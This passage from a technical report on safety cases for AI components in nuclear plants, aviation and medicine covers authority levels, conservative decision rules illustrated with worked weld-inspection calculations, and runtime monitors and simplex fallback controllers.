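The grade has to reflect indirect effects too. The three regulators describe an AI system that analyses a reactor's turbine maintenance data to find tasks that could be reduced. The AI isn't connected to the reactor's protection system, but less maintenance could make the turbine trip more often, and the reactor would then trip as well. If the protection system fails on 1 in 1,000 demands, and turbine trips rise from one to three a year, the expected number of failures to shut down rises from 0.001 to 0.003 a year.

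### Levels of authority in nuclear and aviation

NCC Group proposes four levels of autonomy:

- **Information:** the AI supplies facts or insights that people use in their own decisions.
- **Advice:** the AI suggests an action, and a person must actively accept it.
- **Limited control:** the AI takes simple actions within a narrow scope, such as moving one actuator, and an operator can intervene.
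- **Full autonomy:** the AI plans complex actions that affect several connected systems, probably with little oversight.

It recommends developing and trialling ways to assure the first three before attempting full autonomy. A fully autonomous system has too many possible sequences of actions for anyone to identify all the unsafe ones. NCC Group expects such systems to be limited to settings where all their possible behaviour is safe, such as an enclosed space where a robot can do no serious damage.

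The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI into three levels. At level 1, AI helps people take in and analyse information (1A) or make decisions (1B). At level 2, people and AI work as a team. The AI carries out tasks under a person's direction (2A) or shares decisions with the person more fully (2B). Level 3 is advanced automation, in which the AI decides and acts with little or no human supervision.

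EASA's level 1 roughly matches NCC Group's information and advice, but the higher levels differ because EASA's scale depends mainly on how people and AI divide the work, while NCC Group's also depends on how much of the plant the AI can affect. A component that adjusts one valve within fixed limits, with nobody watching, has the narrow scope of NCC Group's limited control but the lack of supervision of EASA's level 3. A designer needs to know both the limits on the valve and the level of supervision, because they determine how much harm an error can do and whether anyone will notice it.

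In November 2025 EASA began consulting on its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposals concentrate on levels 1 and 2, so they follow much the same order as NCC Group's advice. An application at a low level can still be dangerous. For example, a display that helps a pilot judge whether a runway is clear only assists the pilot, but an error could be fatal. EASA therefore considers how critical an application is as well as its level.

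### The influence of "information only" systems

Information can change what people do even when it comes with no recommendation. NCC Group warns that an AI system may leave out critical information or present a biased selection, and that these failures can be much harder to spot than a false statement. If a language model condenses forty shift-log entries into five and omits an intermittent vibration in a pump, the operator may read five true statements and have no reason to look further.

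Operators can normally consult other sources that could reveal the problem, but only if they have the time and experience. NCC Group points out that an organisation may adopt AI to get through more work or to employ less skilled staff. Either could remove the check that made the information-only role seem safe. A system that retrieves original documents is easier to justify than one that summarises them, because the operator can read the source.

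An output can also come to have more influence when circumstances change. In the earlier example of the twenty valves, a poor AI ranking was harmless because the maintenance team was going to inspect all of them. If the shutdown ends after only twelve inspections, the ranking will have determined which eight valves go uninspected.

To find this kind of influence, designers can ask what people will stop doing, postpone or examine less closely because of the output. If that includes a task that supports safety, the component has more influence than the label "information only" implies.

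### Three ways to justify a role

NCC Group identifies three claims that could justify using an AI component in a safety case. The component's failure may be tolerable, other parts of the system may prevent that failure from causing harm, or the AI may remove larger risks than it adds. A system may need different claims for different hazards.

To claim that a failure is tolerable, the operator has to show that the system stays safe whatever the AI outputs. For example, a component might choose pump settings from a range in which every combination is safe. With two settings of 100 possible values each, engineers can check all 10,000 combinations. Ten such settings have 10^20 combinations, which is too many to check, so engineers would need a physical limit or a mathematical argument that covers them all. NCC Group notes that a random number generator could also meet this test, so the operator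 still has to show that the AI is preferable to the alternatives.

The second claim requires the operator to show that whatever prevents the harm, such as an automatic limit or a human reviewer, is reliable and covers the errors in question. One project in the second sandbox uses AI to pick out items of nuclear waste by sight, and a separate gamma detector then verifies their radioactivity. The AI detects about 80% of the items it should. The detector can reveal that the AI has picked out the wrong item, but it can't catch missed items unless they also pass through it. The project aims to work faster than the existing manual process while matching its record of putting no waste in the wrong category, so the roughly 20% of items that the AI misses need a separate check.

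### Can the benefits outweigh an unknown risk?

The third claim is the hardest to support, because the operator does not know how often the AI fails.

Let *p* be the failure probability, *b* the harm avoided each time the AI is right, and *h* the extra harm each time it is wrong. The average net benefit per use is

(1 − *p*)*b* − *ph*

which is positive only when *p* is less than *b* / (*b* + *h*). The cautious assumption described earlier, *p* = 1, leaves −*h*. It is useful for designing protection, but it can never demonstrate a benefit that depends on the AI being right.

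Some benefits of using AI do not depend on whether its outputs are correct. If a robot reads gauges in a radioactive area, people avoid the radiation dose even when it misreads them. The worst result of a wrong reading may be an unnecessary filter change. If that change carries less risk than the inspection round the robot replaced, a worst-case bound is enough to show that the robot reduces risk, even if every reading is wrong.

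In other cases, a rough bound on *p* may be enough. In an invented example, a robotic glovebox replaces work by hand that gives a technician 0.2 millisieverts (mSv, a unit of radiation dose) per job. Nobody receives a dose if the robot succeeds, but if it fails, someone has to free it and finish the job, and receives 0.5 mSv. The robot reduces the average dose as long as it fails on fewer than 40% of jobs. By the failure-free formula, six representative jobs without a failure would support a failure rate below 40% at 95% confidence.

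The result changes if the robot could also break through the glovebox and release radioactive material. If a release did as much harm as a dose of 2,000 mSv, the robot would be worthwhile only if it caused one on fewer than about 1 in 10,000 jobs. To show this at 95% confidence, testers would need to run 29,956 representative jobs without a release. The three regulators may be right to suggest that the risk of damage to the containment could be negligible compared with the reduction in dose, but a designer cannot assume this when the failure probability is unknown. Participants in the 2023 trial identified a stronger solution, which was to build a containment that could withstand any force the arm might exert in a fault. The trade-off then needs to cover only the failures that people can recover from.

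Comparing the AI only with work by hand could greatly overstate its benefit, because a person could also operate the arms remotely without AI. If this already cut the dose to 0.02 mSv per job, the AI could save only that much. It would then have to fail on fewer than 4% of jobs, and demonstrating this would take 74 representative jobs without a failure.

These calculations use averages, which can hide important differences. A fault in the training data might make every robot at a site fail in the same week, with more serious results than the same number of failures spread over several years. The people who benefit may also be different from those at risk, as when technicians receive less radiation but neighbours face a greater chance of a release. ONR advises dutyholders to consider risk over the system's whole lifetime, which could favour AI that helps to empty an ageing waste store sooner.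 An operator who counts this benefit needs evidence that the AI will speed up the work.

The third claim can therefore justify using a component with undetermined uncertainty when its failures are mild or a rough bound is enough. When a failure could be catastrophic and the AI would be worthwhile only if failure were very unlikely, the operator needs separate protection or a different solution.

### Choosing not to use AI

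Not using AI should be an option from the start. The three regulators point to engineering standards that call for using the most appropriate technology for a task and keeping it as simple as possible, because simple systems have fewer unknown ways to fail. If engineers can write a rule that gives the right answer, conventional software is usually the better choice. NCC Group doubts that operators could justify an AI system that performs slightly better on some inputs but adds serious new hazards.

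AI may also be unsuitable when a failure would be very serious and no conventional system could intervene. But rejecting it may leave people doing dangerous work, so the operator should assess the existing method as carefully as the proposed one.

An operator can also add AI to an existing method instead of replacing it. For instance, a person could make each decision as before, and the AI could alert them when its answer differs, leaving the final decision to them. This could catch mistakes in monotonous work, but NCC Group warns that people may come to rely on the AI to find their errors. The operator should therefore check that people remain as careful as before.

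### Finding the permitted role

A designer can work through the following questions for each kind of output, including cases where the component reports nothing.

1. Could a simpler technology do the job adequately? If so, use that instead.
2. What would people or equipment do differently because of the output, and what is the worst harm that could follow if it were wrong? Include indirect effects, such as extra demands on a protection system.
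3. Is every possible output safe? If so, the component may act without review within the limits that make this true, provided there is evidence that it is useful.
4. If not, can something independent of the component stop every harmful output in time? If so, the component may have limited control, with that protection in place.
5. If not, can a person check the output against other evidence before acting on it, in the time available? If so, the component may give advice. For the most significant plant parts, the advice should only supplement the main safety argument.
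6. If not, would the component still reduce risk at the highest failure probability that the evidence allows, compared with the best alternative? If so, and if the remaining risk is tolerable and ALARP, the operator may use it in exactly the role that the comparison covered.
7. If none of these applies, the output should not influence the decision. The component could still suggest extra inspections, as long as nobody drops or postpones an existing one to make room for them.

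## Conservative decision rules

After a designer has settled which decisions a component may influence, the operator still has to decide what to do with each output. If the component marks a weld as sound, for instance, the operator could skip the weld, inspect it anyway or ask for a second opinion. An operator who does not know the component's failure probability cannot weigh the effort saved against the chance of missing a defect, and so needs a conservative decision rule, which keeps harm within a limit even if the output is wrong.

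The main rules differ in what the designer has to know before using them.

| Rule | What the operator does | What the designer needs to know | Does it work with no probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way use | Lets the output add precautions but never remove them | Which actions are precautions, and how well the existing method works | Yes |
| Fixed safety margin | Shifts the output by a set amount towards the safe side | A limit on how wrong the output can be | Only if physics or the design sets the limit |
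| Worst-case choice (maximin) | Chooses the option whose worst result is least bad | The options, the possible circumstances and the result of each combination | Yes |
| Least maximum regret | Chooses the option that could fall least far behind the best one in hindsight | The same as for worst-case choice | Yes |
| Worst case over a set of probabilities | Finds each option's worst average result over all the probabilities that the evidence allows, and chooses the best of these | Defensible limits on the probabilities | No |
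| Info-gap robustness | Chooses the option that stays acceptable over the largest error in an estimate | An estimate, and the worst acceptable result | Yes |
| Agreement voting | Acts when a set number of components agree | How often the components fail together | Yes to run the vote, no to show that it is safe |
| Safe default | Takes a safe action, chosen in advance, when an output is missing or doubtful | An action that is safe in all relevant circumstances, and a way to recognise doubt | Yes |

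### One-way use

In one-way use, AI outputs can add precautions to the existing method but cannot remove any. Even if every output is wrong, the operator keeps all the existing protection and only wastes effort on unnecessary precautions. The designer therefore does not need to estimate the AI's performance.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has written this rule into law for software that alerts clinicians to urgent cases among medical scans. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) defines the software as a device that does not remove cases from the reading queue. The usual standard of care remains the default for every patient, so a radiologist still reads any scan the software wrongly passes over.

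People can undo this protection by how they use the software. One risk the FDA lists is that clinicians might use the alerts to help with diagnosis, which is outside their intended purpose. A clinician who took the absence of an alert as a sign of good health might read the scan less carefully, and the software would then have removed a precaution.

### Fixed safety margins

A fixed margin works only if someone can justify a limit on the error. For example, runnier sludge might require more empty space in the container. If the readings from the sludge component described earlier were never wrong by more than 4 units, the operator could treat the sludge as 4 units runnier than each reading indicates. A range that contains the true value 90% of the time would not be enough, because one reading in ten could be off by more than the margin.

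When nobody can bound the component's error, the designer can look for another source that limits the quantity being measured. For example, the chemistry of the tank might rule out sludge below a certain stiffness. The operator could then fill every container as if it held the runniest sludge the chemistry allows. This is safe, but it makes the component unnecessary because its reading no longer affects the decision.

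### Comparing the rules on 1,000 welds

The following numerical example makes the other rules easier to compare. It is invented, except for the inspectors' 90% detection rate, which comes from the 2023 trial by ONR and the Environment Agency.

Suppose a site has 1,000 welds, of which 20 are defective. Inspectors who examine every weld find 18 of the defects on average and miss 2. If the AI can only add inspections, the inspectors will still miss at most 2 on average, whatever the AI does, as long as they stay as good as before. If they came to rely on the AI and found only 60% of the defects, they would miss 8.

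Now suppose that the AI exempts 400 welds from inspection, and let *m* be the share of the defective welds that it wrongly exempts. Nobody looks at those 20*m* defects, and the inspectors miss 10% of the rest. The number of missed defects is

20*m* + 0.1 × 20(1 − *m*) = 2 + 18*m*

which lies between 2 and 20. If an inspection costs 1 unit and a missed defect costs 1,000, inspecting everything costs 1,000 + 2,000 = 3,000. Using the exemptions costs 600 + 1,000(2 + 18*m*), or 2,600 + 18,000*m*.

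| | Inspect every weld | Let the AI exempt 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if the AI exempts no defective welds (*m* = 0) | 3,000 | 2,600 |
| Cost if it exempts all of them (*m* = 1) | 3,000 | 20,600 |
| Worst cost | 3,000 | 20,600 |
| Greatest regret | 400 | 17,600 |

"Maximin" means maximising the minimum reward or, when outcomes are measured as costs, minimising the largest cost. An operator who follows this rule inspects every weld, because the worst cost of doing so is 3,000, compared with 20,600 for the other option.

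Regret is how much more an option costs than the best option in the same circumstances. If the AI turns out to be perfect, an operator who inspected everything will have spent 400 more than necessary. If it exempts every defective weld, an operator who trusted it will be 17,600 worse off than one who inspected everything. Inspecting everything again has the smaller maximum regret.

The two rules can disagree when precautions are expensive. Suppose each inspection costs 30 units because the inspectors have to work in a radioactive area. Inspecting everything then costs 32,000, while using the AI's exemptions costs between 20,000 and 38,000. Worst-case choice still selects full inspection, because 32,000 is less than 38,000. But the greatest regret is now 12,000 for full inspection and 6,000 for the exemptions, so the least-regret rule selects the exemptions.

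As a compromise, inspectors can also check a random third of the exempted welds. The cost then lies between 24,000 and 36,000, and the greatest regret falls to 4,000. The spot checks also provide more direct evidence about *m* than either of the original options.

### Using limits on the probability

Suppose the inspection cost is again 1 and the designer can show that *m* is at most 2%. The worst average cost of the exemptions is then 2,960, slightly less than the cost of inspecting everything. If the evidence only supports a limit of 5%, the worst average cost is 3,500 and the operator should keep the inspections. With no evidence, *m* could be anything up to 100%, and this rule gives the same answer as worst-case choice.

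Filling the gap by treating every value of *m* as equally likely makes a specific claim about likelihood. Ben-Haim (2010), the engineer who developed info-gap decision theory, warns that people commonly mistake a uniform distribution for an expression of maximum ignorance. The assumption can also lead to paradox. If every value of *m* is equally likely, the average is 50% and the exemptions would cost 11,600. But someone could instead treat every value of *m*² as equally likely, where *m*² is the chance that the AI wrongly exempts two independent defective welds in a row. The average value of *m* then becomes two-thirds and the cost rises to 14,600, although nobody has learned anything new about the AI.

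### How much evidence the exemptions need

The exemptions break even when 2,600 + 18,000*m* = 3,000, or *m* = 2.2%. By the failure-free test formula, testers need 134 representative defective welds with no wrong exemptions to show at 95% confidence that *m* is no higher than this.

At a site where 2% of welds are defective, finding 134 defective welds would require examining about 6,700 welds, or about 7,400 if inspectors find only 90% of defects. The inspectors' sample would also be biased, because the defects they find are probably easier to see than the ones they miss. If the AI has trouble with the same defects as the inspectors, the test will overstate its performance.

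The result also leaves a 5% doubt that *m* is at most 2.2%. In the worst case consistent with that doubt, the chance of a wrong exemption is 7.1%, and the exemptions cost about 3,880. An operator who applies the worst-case rule to this doubt will therefore keep inspecting. One way to meet this stricter standard is to show with 99% confidence that *m* is at most 1.2%, which takes 382 error-free specimens.

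Nuclear weld manufacturers have few defects, so they may be unable to supply this many. Rarity alone doesn't make the task much harder, because when there are fewer defects to miss, the AI can miss a larger share of them and still break even. The task becomes much harder when missed defects are also very costly. Suppose only 1 weld in 1,000 is defective and a missed defect costs 100,000. The break-even value of *m* falls to 0.44%, and showing that the AI meets it takes 673 defective specimens with no misses. Finding that many real defects would mean examining about 673,000 welds.

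### Info-gap robustness

Info-gap decision theory is meant for situations in which people have an estimate but do not know how wrong it could be. The designer chooses the worst acceptable result and then works out, for each option, how far the truth could be from the estimate before the result became unacceptable. That distance is the option's robustness, and the designer prefers the most robust option.

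In symbols, the robustness of a decision *d* is

α̂(*d*) = the largest α for which *r*(*d*, *u*) ≥ *r*\* for every *u* in *U*(α, *ũ*)

where *u* is the unknown quantity, *ũ* is the estimate of it, *r* is the reward, *r*\* is the lowest acceptable reward and *U*(α, *ũ*) is the set of values within a distance α of the estimate. With costs, the inequality points the other way.

Suppose developers estimate that the AI wrongly exempts 1% of defective welds, and the site can accept a total cost of 3,500. If the operator uses the exemptions, the cost stays within this limit until the actual error rate, *m*, reaches 5%, so their robustness is 4 percentage points. Full inspection costs 3,000 at any *m*, so it is more robust and the operator should choose it.

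If the site can only accept a cost of up to 2,900, the info-gap choice changes. Full inspection always exceeds this limit, but the exemptions meet it as long as *m* is at most 1.7%, so an operator using info-gap would choose the exemptions. An operator using worst-case choice would still inspect everything. Ben-Haim uses reversals of this kind to argue that the two rules are different. He would choose the more robust option even if the decision maker knew that the uncertainty was large enough to allow an unacceptable result.

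This could be dangerous if a budget sets the acceptable cost. The operator in the last example would risk a cost of 20,600 for a chance of staying under 2,900. For a safety decision, the limit should apply to the harm itself. If the site can accept at most 3 missed defects, the exemptions meet that limit only up to *m* = 5.6%, while full inspection always meets it.

Info-gap has the advantage of not requiring a known worst case. Ben-Haim points out that someone who has no idea how wrong an estimate could be cannot apply worst-case choice. This matters for quantities with no obvious upper limit, such as how fast a crack might grow. It matters less for the weld example, because *m* cannot be more than 100%.

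### Criticism of info-gap

Critics argue that the result depends too much on the estimate. *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, on a website that criticises the theory, includes the estimate in the symbol for robustness to emphasise its central role. In the weld example with a cost limit of 3,500, changing the estimate from 1% to 4% reduces the robustness of the exemptions from 4 percentage points to 1. If the 1% estimate came from a misleading test, the 4 points of robustness might be of little value.

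Ben-Haim replies that the method does not assume the estimate is right. He rejects the criticism that it examines only values near the estimate, because it considers larger and larger errors, usually without limit. This describes the calculation fairly, but the designer still has to decide whether a robustness of 4 points is enough, which Ben-Haim accepts is a value judgement. When the component's uncertainty is undetermined, the designer has little basis for that judgement, because nobody can say whether an error of 4 points would be unusual.

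There is also a dispute about whether info-gap is new. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) refers to a formal proof about its relationship to maximin. Ben-Haim agrees that an observer can always describe an info-gap choice as a maximin choice by assuming that the decision maker had a suitable belief about how large the error could be. However, he argues that decision makers cannot adjust their own beliefs to make the two choices match. The dispute matters little to an operator, who has the same doubtful estimate whatever the method is called.

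A more practical danger is that readers of a safety case may mistake info-gap robustness for reliability. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) explains that when probabilities are available, engineers usually define a system's robustness as the probability that it will not fail. Info-gap robustness contains no probability. Ben-Haim describes theorems showing that a more robust choice is also more likely to succeed, but only under particular conditions. The theorems also do not give the probability of success, which might be very small.

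### Agreement voting

Participants in the 2023 trial suggested that a voting system such as "two out of four" could make an AI system more robust. With two-out-of-four voting, four components assess the same case, and the system acts if at least two of them signal that action is needed. A single false alarm therefore cannot trigger the action, and the system can still act if two components miss the problem.

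Suppose four models each miss 10% of defective welds, and the system exempts a weld unless at least two models flag it. It wrongly exempts a defective weld only when three or four models miss the defect. If they make mistakes independently, the probability is

4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.1⁴ = 0.0037

or 0.37%. This is well below the break-even value of 2.2%. If the system still exempts 400 welds, the total cost is about 2,670, which is less than the cost of inspecting everything.

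Now suppose that all four models miss the same 5% of defects and make their remaining mistakes independently. Each model still misses 10% of defects overall, so testing them one at a time would give the same results as before. But the vote now misses 5.05% of defects, about fourteen times as many. The exemptions cost about 3,510, and the operator would do better to inspect everything.

Using more models and exempting a weld only when none of them flags it would not solve this, because they could all miss the same 5%. As with the ensembles described earlier, models trained on similar data are likely to share mistakes. Rare defects are a particular concern, because NCC Group expects AI components to do better on inputs that are common in their training data.

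Mixing different kinds of evidence should reduce shared failures. ONR and the Environment Agency suggest several sources of diversity, including different AI systems, conventional systems and digital twins, which are computer models of the plant. An ultrasonic test, for example, might find a crack that does not show up on a radiograph. But some welds may be hard to inspect by any method, perhaps because of their shape, so even very different methods can fail on the same weld. Testers don't have enough defective specimens to measure how often this happens.

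When the models' uncertainty is undetermined, a vote among models is weak grounds for removing a precaution but more useful for adding one. If every weld gets its normal inspection, and a second inspection whenever any model flags it, the site is no worse off than before when all the models make the same mistake.

### Defaulting to a safe action

The 2023 participants recommended that a system containing AI should automatically enter a safe state if the AI fails, and that the operator should then have enough time to make an informed decision. This approach requires no probability estimate if the default action is safe in all relevant circumstances. For an AI that selects welds for inspection, the default could be to inspect the weld.

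Some systems have no simple safe state. Participants asked whether the robotic glovebox had one. Stopping the arms might be safe when they are empty but not when they are holding an open container of radioactive powder. A self-driving car that stops when its camera fails is safe in a car park but could cause a collision on a motorway. The designer may need a different default for each stage of the task, and the system must tell which stage it is in without relying on the failed component.

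A safe default also needs a trigger. An obvious fault, such as a missing output, can easily trigger it, but a confident wrong answer will not, because it looks like normal operation. The default therefore does not replace the other rules unless the operator always uses it, and then the AI has no influence.

### Objections to worst-case reasoning

Worst-case choice ignores likelihood, which is wasteful when there is good evidence for the probabilities. Suppose the AI is perfect except for a one-in-a-million chance of exempting every defective weld. The exemptions would cost almost exactly 2,600 on average, but the worst-case rule would still reject them because they could cost 20,600. With good evidence for the one-in-a-million figure, the operator should use the probabilities instead, but nobody can defend such a figure when the uncertainty is undetermined.

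The worst case may also be more plausible than it looks. An AI component would be unlikely to exempt 20 unrelated defects, but if a bad batch of welding wire caused all 20, and the training data contained nothing similar, the component could easily treat them all the same way.

A second objection is that worst-case choice can rule out useful systems. In the weld example, it rejects the exemptions unless an inspection costs more than 45 units, however good the AI is. An AI that wrongly exempted only 0.1% of defective welds would save 382 units per 1,000 welds, but the operator would never get that saving. The rule can even assume that an AI component performs worse than chance. Choosing 400 welds at random would exempt 40% of the defective ones on average and cost 9,800 units, less than half the AI's worst-case cost.

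The designer can sometimes address this by making the worst case less harmful. Suppose the AI may exempt only 400 welds on drains, 8 of which are defective, and each missed defect there causes 50 units of harm. Inspecting all 400 would find 7.2 defects on average. Skipping them all would add at most 360 units of harm and save 400 units of inspection, so the exemptions are acceptable even if the AI is always wrong. But the operator could also skip all 400 welds without using AI, so they still need evidence that the AI is useful, as with NCC Group's random number generator.

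When the worst case cannot be made mild, rejecting the system may still be right, even though people must then keep doing the work. An operator who expects a large benefit has a reason to pay for evidence that would bound *m*, and can then use the less strict rule that works with a set of probabilities.

The answer also depends on which cases the designer lists. If the list stops at *m* = 2%, perhaps because developers never saw a worse result, the worst cost of the exemptions is 2,960 and the operator accepts them. If it stops at 3%, the worst cost is 3,140 and the operator rejects them. A designer who wants approval could get it by leaving out the 3% case. At the other extreme, someone can nearly always imagine a disaster that would rule out every option.

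Probability calculations also leave out hazards that nobody has thought of, but worst-case choice makes the omissions easier to find, since a reviewer can read the list and ask why it stops where it does. It helps if the people who write the list do not stand to gain from the decision. ONR and the Environment Agency recommend validating a system according to the consequences of failure and any unintended consequences that "could reasonably occur". This excludes far-fetched cases, but people still have to judge what is reasonable.

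Finally, if every option has an intolerable worst case, even the least bad one is unacceptable. The designer then has to change the component's role or find separate protection.

### When a precaution causes harm elsewhere

These rules all depend on knowing which direction is safe, but an action that reduces one risk can increase another. In the earlier turbine example from CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, less maintenance could lead to more reactor trips, and the regulators consider avoiding undue stress on the reactor's protection system a key safety principle.

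One-way use would stop the AI from reducing maintenance, but letting it add tasks without limit could cause the same problem. If it added 50 tasks a year, each with a 2% chance of a mistake that trips the turbine, there would be one more trip a year on average. With the starting figures used earlier, this would double the expected number of failures to shut down the reactor from 0.001 to 0.002 a year.

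A default intended to be safe could increase the risk of failure. Tripping the turbine whenever a monitoring component reported a possible fault would protect the turbine but put the reactor at greater risk. Nine false alarms a year would raise the number of trips from one to ten and the expected failures to 0.01.

Inspections have a similar drawback when inspectors receive a radiation dose. Suppose each inspection gives an inspector 0.05 mSv. If an AI component adds 200 inspections, the team receives 10 mSv more in total, and if the component's requests are no better than random, few of those inspections will find anything. The operator can cap the number of added inspections. With a cap of 40, the extra dose is at most 2 mSv, and the inspectors still miss no more defects than before.

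The dose also affects how much evidence an exemption needs. In the weld example, if the dose raised the cost of an inspection from 1 unit to 10, the exemptions would break even at *m* = 22%, and 12 error-free specimens would be enough to show with 95% confidence that *m* is no higher than that. It is hard to decide how much dose is worth accepting to avoid a missed defect. The answer can change which option is conservative, so the operator should agree on it with the people affected before looking at the AI's results.

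False alarms can cause physical damage too. ONR notes that they create extra re-work when AI checks welds. Suppose a component wrongly flags 5% of the 980 sound welds, and welders replace all 49 without checking them again. If 2% of the replacements are defective, the repairs introduce about one new defect. A second inspection before any repair would prevent most of this harm, but it would take time and could add to the radiation dose.

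In medicine, the harm can be a delay. The triage software keeps every scan in the queue, but the FDA recognises that an alert for one patient may delay the review of another's images. Suppose a radiologist takes 10 minutes to read each scan, and an urgent scan that the software has missed is second in the queue. If the software wrongly flags five scans further back and the radiologist reads those first, the urgent patient waits an hour instead of 10 minutes. The FDA therefore requires developers to show that the software triages effectively, for example by reducing the time before prioritised images are reviewed. The average time could fall even if a few patients waited much longer, so a hospital should also set a maximum wait for scans without an alert.

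A designer can handle these conflicts by setting a separate limit for each kind of harm, such as missed defects, radiation dose and demands on the protection system, and then checking each option's worst case against every limit. Combining the harms into a single total can hide a breach of one limit, because reductions in other harms can offset it. If no option meets every limit, the designer needs evidence that rules out some of the worst cases, or a role for the AI in which its errors do less harm.

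## Automatic limits and checks on the output

An AI component can issue commands faster than people can check them, so equipment often has to enforce limits on harm. The safest equipment makes every possible output harmless, so nobody has to work out which outputs are wrong. If some outputs can still cause harm, a monitor has to stop them in time, and the risk then includes failures of the monitor.

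### Making every output safe

The format of an output may already limit it, as when a component can only choose one of five inspection dates. Otherwise, as NCC Group suggests, conventional software can cap a value, or a physical stop can keep a valve from opening far enough to exceed a set flow. The physical stop still works if the computer crashes, while the software cap works only if every command passes through it.

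Limits on single values may not be enough, because an output can also cause harm by changing too quickly. NCC Group warns that AI components can be so sensitive to noise that their outputs oscillate even when the true signal is constant. Suppose an AI component controls a coolant valve that is safe at any position between 10% and 60% open. If the valve swung between 10% and 60% every second, it would stay within its limits but could cause damaging pressure surges. The designer could also limit the valve's speed to one percentage point per second, so that a full swing takes at least 50 seconds.

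Capping a command may not keep its result within the same limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic limits on a modified F-16 fighter jet. One limit kept the commanded load between 0.2 and 4 g, where 1 g is normal gravity. When the pilot deliberately asked for much more, the capped command stayed within the limit, but the measured load exceeded it by fractions of a g because the aircraft took time to respond. The simplified model behind the cap had predicted no overshoot. Designers should therefore set the cap inside the real limit, with a margin based on measurements of the actual equipment.

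### The robotic glovebox

Participants in the 2023 trial proposed stronger containment for the robotic glovebox, which is a physical limit of this kind. ONR and the Environment Agency describe it as able to withstand "all postulated fault forces" from the arm. Postulated forces are only those that designers have thought of, so designers need to look for the largest force that is physically possible.

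That force may be much larger than the motors' push. In an invented example, the motors can push with 500 newtons, and the moving parts have an effective mass of 20 kg. At 1 metre per second, the arm carries 10 joules of energy. If it hits a wall and stops within 5 mm, absorbing that energy takes an average force of 2,000 newtons, in addition to the motors' push. Halving the speed reduces the 2,000 newtons to 500. A tool in the gripper could also concentrate the force on a small area.

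Participants also considered using a weaker arm or a layout in which the arm cannot hit the containment. Either would reduce the strength the walls need. ONR and the Environment Agency note that some protections may be practical only in new designs, so an operator with an existing glovebox may have to limit the arm instead.

With strong containment, the risk of a release through the wall hardly depends on how likely the AI is to fail, but the arm could still spill powder inside or process material badly. Participants therefore suggested equipment to detect unintended effects, such as more dust or waste than expected. Staff also need a way to replace cameras and other parts without creating a new route for a release.

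### Monitoring the environment, the component and its behaviour

In their safety case templates for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide monitors by whether they check a component's environment, internal state or behaviour. NCC Group's 2026 report uses the same division, and both documents come from Adelard.

An environment monitor checks whether conditions are within the operating envelope. For example, a photocell can detect too little light for a drone's camera, and the drone can then slow down or land. In a plant, the operator could also prevent the problem by installing extra lamps.

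This works well when a simple sensor can measure the condition directly. Recognising an image that is unlike the training images is much harder, because a detector for unfamiliar inputs has to learn from the same training data as the component. NCC Group advises against relying heavily on such detectors. The monitor can also fail along with the component if they share equipment. For example, if the monitor measures the light level using the component's own camera, a faulty camera can give both wrong information. The 2023 participants thought it would be difficult to train an AI system to recognise a failed camera or lamp, and recommended protection that does not use AI.

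A monitor of the internal state, which Adelard calls a health monitor, looks for signs that the component is not working properly. It might track unusual patterns of activation in a neural network, heavy use of computing resources or a low confidence value. The usual response is to withhold the output and send the case to a person or another system. But these signals come from the component itself, so whatever causes the component to fail can also cause the monitor to miss the failure.

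NCC Group warns that a confidence value is at best an approximation, and that nobody should interpret it as a probability or base reliability calculations on it. This is an expert judgement, but a method that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues describe helps to explain it. Developers train a model to produce a confidence value *c* along with its prediction *P*. During training, they score the model on

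*cP* + (1 − *c*)*T*

where *T* is the true answer. A low *c* moves the scored prediction closer to the truth, so the model benefits from reporting low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. To stop it from reporting low confidence every time, developers add a penalty for low values of *c*.

The confidence value therefore depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose the penalty is −λ ln *c*, where *c* is the confidence value and developers choose the weight λ. If the average squared error on a certain kind of image is 0.5, training pushes *c* towards the value that minimises 0.5*c*² − λ ln *c*, which is √λ. A weight of 0.09 gives a confidence of 0.3, and a weight of 0.36 gives 0.6, even though the predictions are equally accurate.

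A value like this can still be a useful trigger if tests show that errors are more common when it is low. As with calibration, the results apply only to the model version and mix of inputs tested.

Another method makes small changes to the most influential parts of an input and counts how often the answer stays the same. If 95 of 100 altered images still produce the answer "scratch", the confidence is 0.95. A stable answer can still be wrong, as can an answer that an ensemble agrees on. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues consider this method unsuitable for recognising unfamiliar inputs.

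A behaviour monitor compares the component's outputs, or their effects, with limits on quantities such as speed, force and position. It can block a command, replace it with a safer one or stop the machine. For the glovebox, the 2023 participants suggested using equipment without AI to confirm the arm's movements one at a time. If a command moves the arm 5 cm to the left, sensors in the joints could confirm that it moved that far before the next movement starts.

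This kind of monitor misses wrong outputs that look normal. "Sound" is an ordinary answer for the weld model, so no limit on the output would reveal a cracked weld. The monitor can also share the component's errors if it relies on the same estimates. If the AI's vision system places a wall 20 cm too far away, and the monitor uses that estimate, both will classify a dangerous movement as safe. A contact switch on the wall would avoid this error.

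Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues keep AI out of the monitors in their template because AI could make the monitors' behaviour impossible to verify. NCC Group accepts that some AI behaviour may be too complex for anything except another AI system to monitor. The second system's uncertainty would usually be undetermined too. It might catch some errors, but the safety case could not rely on it for any particular reduction in risk.

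### Handing control to a simpler controller

In a simplex architecture, a complex controller, here the AI, normally runs the system, and a monitor switches to a simple, verified controller when the system approaches an unsafe condition. This is a form of runtime assurance, the practice of checking and correcting a system while it operates. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the aim is to limit the AI's authority, not to make the AI verifiable. The backup should work on a different principle because, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out, copies of a learned component can share design faults.

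In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built such a system to balance a pole on the end of a motorised arm. A small neural network with 769 adjustable values normally controlled the motor. The backup was a standard controller that applied a correction proportional to the error.

The monitor worked as follows:

1. Every 2 milliseconds, it calculated an instability index from the angles and speeds of the pole and arm. A value of 0 meant perfect balance, and 1 marked the edge of the region from which the backup could be expected to recover.
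2. If the index reached 1, or the network failed to deliver its output on time, the monitor switched to the backup.
3. The backup kept control until the index fell below 0.1, which prevented rapid switching back and forth.

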